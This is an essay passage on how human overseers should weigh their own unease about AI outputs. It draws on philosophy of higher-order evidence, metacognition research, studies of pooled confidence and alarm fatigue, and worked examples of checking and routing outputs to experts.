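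Most of this work concerns people's own memories and reasoning. *Metacognition and endorsement* discusses how to form beliefs responsibly from sources that are sometimes wrong, and argues that monitoring one's own mind probably helps people do this with their memories. But Michaelian (2012) argues in *(Social) Metacognition and (Self-)Trust* that monitoring other people for signs of untrustworthiness does little to make what we learn from them reliable. If an AI's output is more like someone else's statement than a memory, overseers may have better grounds for trusting unease about their own verdict than unease about the output.

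### Evidence about one's own competence

The hospital manager in the earlier example was uneasy about more correct notes than wrong ones, so for a reliabilist, this unease does not justify doubting a note. An evidentialist might disagree, because the manager has good reason to think that normal test results are reassuring, and a mistake in the note may be the best explanation available to them. Their doubt would then be justified but misleading. Someone who insists on a track record would tell the manager not to reject any notes, since the manager has no record of judging them.

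The manager also knows that they have no medical training. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well a person is thinking rather than about the question itself. Christensen (2021), in *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, gives the example of a pilot, Amelia, who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a more distant airport. She then notices that she is flying at 11,000 feet, where a lack of oxygen may be impairing her judgment. Her calculation is in fact perfect, but she can't rely on feeling clear-headed, because people short of oxygen often feel fine.

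Christensen thinks Amelia should become less confident that she has enough fuel. She cannot argue that her mind must be working because the instruments show enough fuel and she reached the same answer. That argument relies on the calculation in doubt. Christensen's Independence principle requires her to judge her reliability without using the reasoning she has cause to question. Likewise, the manager cannot use their own opinion of the notes to prove that they are good at judging notes.

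Christensen (2010), in *Higher Order Evidence*, acknowledges that following the principle may violate an ideal of rationality even when it is the most rational response, since Amelia has to set aside a calculation that really does support her answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a further objection by Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. If doubts about one's own thinking can override any rule of reasoning, they can also override the rule for when to give way to such doubts. Adding another rule to govern that one repeats the problem. If some rule cannot be overridden, it is unclear why the same could not be true of the ordinary rules of evidence.

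Lasonen-Aarnio and others conclude that the pilot should stay confident about the fuel while believing that her evidence probably doesn't support that confidence. Sophie Horowitz objects that a pilot who did this on many flights could count each confident answer as a success and conclude that altitude never affected her, which is absurd. Other philosophers think the pilot should dismiss the warning altogether, which critics regard as dogmatic.

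These defences of confidence help the pilot because her calculation is right, but they are little help to the manager, whose reasoning about the blood test is wrong. Both sides can therefore agree that a confident verdict is unjustified when the person really is incompetent. The dispute matters more when a competent overseer has been given a misleading reason for self-doubt. *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives a similar case, in which someone who saw a person close up learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident. It isn't obvious how far that general finding should outweigh what the witness saw, or how far overseers' poor average results should outweigh a specialist's particular doubt.

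Philosophers also disagree about where the burden of proof lies. Under one version of Independence, people should revise a belief unless they have good independent reason to trust it. Under another, they should revise it only if they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. Christensen and Katia Vavova argue that the first, stricter version leads to scepticism. That objection is serious for a rule about all of a person's beliefs, but less serious for a rule about one job, because an overseer who has no independent reason to trust their judgment on a subject can pass the output to someone who does.

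### Looking further and rejecting

A feeling can prompt someone to act without first leading to a belief. Arango-Muñoz (2014), in *Metacognitive Feelings, Self-Ascriptions and Mental Actions*, distinguishes rules for action, such as "if it feels as though you know, try to remember", from rules for forming beliefs, such as "if it feels as though you know, believe that you can remember". Rules for action are judged by whether the actions succeed, and rules for belief by whether the beliefs are reliable. Monkeys and young children seem able to follow rules for action without forming beliefs about their own minds.

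An overseer needs only a rule for action to look further at an output, but normally needs to believe the output is wrong to reject it. Neither of Arango-Muñoz's rules supplies that belief. Rejecting an output, unlike looking further, can also discard a correct one. In the running example, if the overseer rejected every uneasy case, 69% of the rejected outputs would be correct. That share would be 96% if only 1% of accepted outputs were wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can itself introduce inaccuracies.

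If a check can reliably distinguish right outputs from wrong ones, rejecting an output without checking it makes sense only when the effort of checking outweighs the expected loss from discarding a correct output. In the running example, that effort would have to outweigh 69% of the value of a correct output. This may be true for an advertising slogan, because the overseer can easily ask for another, but it usually won't be for a diagnosis. OpenAI's promise to block launches over qualitative concerns is easiest to defend if the delay gives people time to investigate.

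### Checks that do not depend on the overseer

A second look by the same person helps most when they already understand the subject. Suppose half of the outputs are wrong, and the second look provides new evidence that is independent of the first and equally good. It would multiply d′ by about 1.4, raising accuracy from 84% to 92% for someone with a d′ of 2, but only from 56% to 58% for someone with a d′ of 0.3. Even these gains are optimistic, because rereading doesn't supply knowledge the person lacked the first time. If that missing knowledge makes a correct output look wrong, rereading may only make them more confident in their mistake.

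Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and later asked for a second guess. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error, but by only about a tenth as much as averaging with another person's guess. When the second guess came three weeks after the first, the benefit was about a third of that from another person's guess. The study used numerical estimates, but its results suggest that an overseer should wait before rereading and that asking a colleague is usually more useful.

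In the mathematical model in *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025), people should keep their own answer when the AI's confidence is so low that they are more likely to be right than it is, and otherwise adopt the AI's. People who perform at chance should always defer to the AI. But the model includes only these two choices. An overseer who can't improve on the AI's answer may still be able to send it to someone who can, so lacking a better answer is not a reason to approve it.

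An overseer can use the AI's confidence to help decide what to check. By Li and Steyvers' formula, a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 75% of the time will together reach 78% accuracy if the AI's confidence separates its right and wrong answers with a score of 0.76. If the AI is right only 70% of the time but scores 0.90, the pair will reach 80%. In their experiment, 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common, and they made better decisions when the AI's confidence was more informative. Using the AI's confidence this way doesn't depend on the person knowing the subject, but it fails when the AI is confidently wrong.

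Gaube and colleagues describe oversight shared among several people, in which an operator monitors individual outputs and an expert in the field reviews borderline cases. But an operator who doesn't know the field well enough may not know which cases are borderline. The employer should then send outputs to the expert by subject or at random, rather than rely on the operator's unease.

Software can perform some checks. A programmer can run generated code on cases with known answers, although the code may still fail on untested cases. A proof checker can verify that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules, even if the overseer doesn't understand the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem people wanted to prove. Debate between AIs can give a non-expert reasons to doubt a claim, but the non-expert has to judge those reasons.

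### Pooling several people's doubts

Two people's unease can be much more informative than one person's. Suppose 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, and two overseers are each uneasy about 40% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones. If only one overseer reviews an output and is uneasy, it has a 3.9% chance of being wrong. If both review it and are uneasy, the chance is 14%, provided their reactions are otherwise independent. If both react to the same clumsy sentence, the second person's unease adds little information. If they share a misconception that makes correct outputs look wrong, their agreement will mislead them further.

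Experiments on explicit confidence show that relying on it can help or hurt. Koriat (2012) paired people who had answered the same questions separately and took the answer of whoever was more confident. This beat the better member of the pair on questions that most people got right, but made the results worse on questions that most people got wrong. Bahrami and colleagues (2010) let pairs discuss their disagreements about faint visual patterns. Pairs with similar ability did better than their better member, but pairs with very different ability did worse.

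Ralf Kurvers and colleagues (2016) found a similar limit when they combined independent diagnoses of skin and breast cancer from more than 140 doctors. Following the more confident doctor helped when the doctors were about equally accurate, but not when their accuracy differed greatly. A company should therefore collect overseers' ratings before they talk to each other, and pool ratings only from people with similar track records on the subject. None of these studies measured unease about an AI's output.

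### Training people to sense their errors

Jason Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained people on a perceptual task over several sessions, giving one group feedback on their confidence ratings and another feedback on their answers. They reported that only the group with feedback on confidence became better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and that this gain carried over to a memory task.

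Martin Rouy and colleagues (2022) could not reproduce the improvement from training. They pointed out that the original participants had earned no reward for their ratings in the first session, and that the instructions for the confidence scale did not match the later rewards. Either problem could have produced an apparent gain. When they corrected both, they found moderate evidence that training had no effect.

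Nadia Haddara and Dobromir Rahnev (2022) tested simpler feedback in two experiments with a total of 518 people, about half of whom learned after every trial whether they had been right. The feedback reduced response bias and improved calibration, but even after seven days it had not improved people's d′ or how well their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Feedback may therefore teach overseers how seriously to take their unease without improving their ability to sense errors.

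Simple perceptual tasks may offer little to learn, so these results don't rule out improvement in more complex work. Teaching people about particular faults, as the neonatal nurses' programme did, seems more promising than general confidence training.

### The cost of false alarms

False alarms take time to check, and they can also teach people to ignore warnings. In a review of drug-safety alerts, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. James Bliss and colleagues (1995) found that about nine in ten participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms had been true. If colleagues treated an overseer's unease this way when only 3.9% of it was justified, they would ignore about 96% of the warnings, including nearly all the correct ones. When missing an error would do enough harm, they should check every warning.

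Frequent false alarms do not always make people ignore warnings. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied warnings of possible collisions at American air traffic control centres. Nearly half the warnings were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were not clearly less responsive. Controllers can quickly check a warning against the aircraft on their screens, whereas checking a doubt about a long legal summary might take hours.

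An employer can reduce the damage by letting overseers record unease without formally objecting, then choosing which cases to check. This is especially useful when specialists have little time. In the example with a 10% error rate, a specialist who could check only 50 of the 1,000 accepted outputs would find about 15 errors by choosing at random from the uneasy cases, compared with about five by choosing at random from all 1,000. With a 1% error rate, the specialist would find about two errors instead of an average of 0.5. If some errors would do much more harm than others, the specialist should start with the cases where the chance of an error multiplied by the harm it would do is highest, even if some of them caused no unease.
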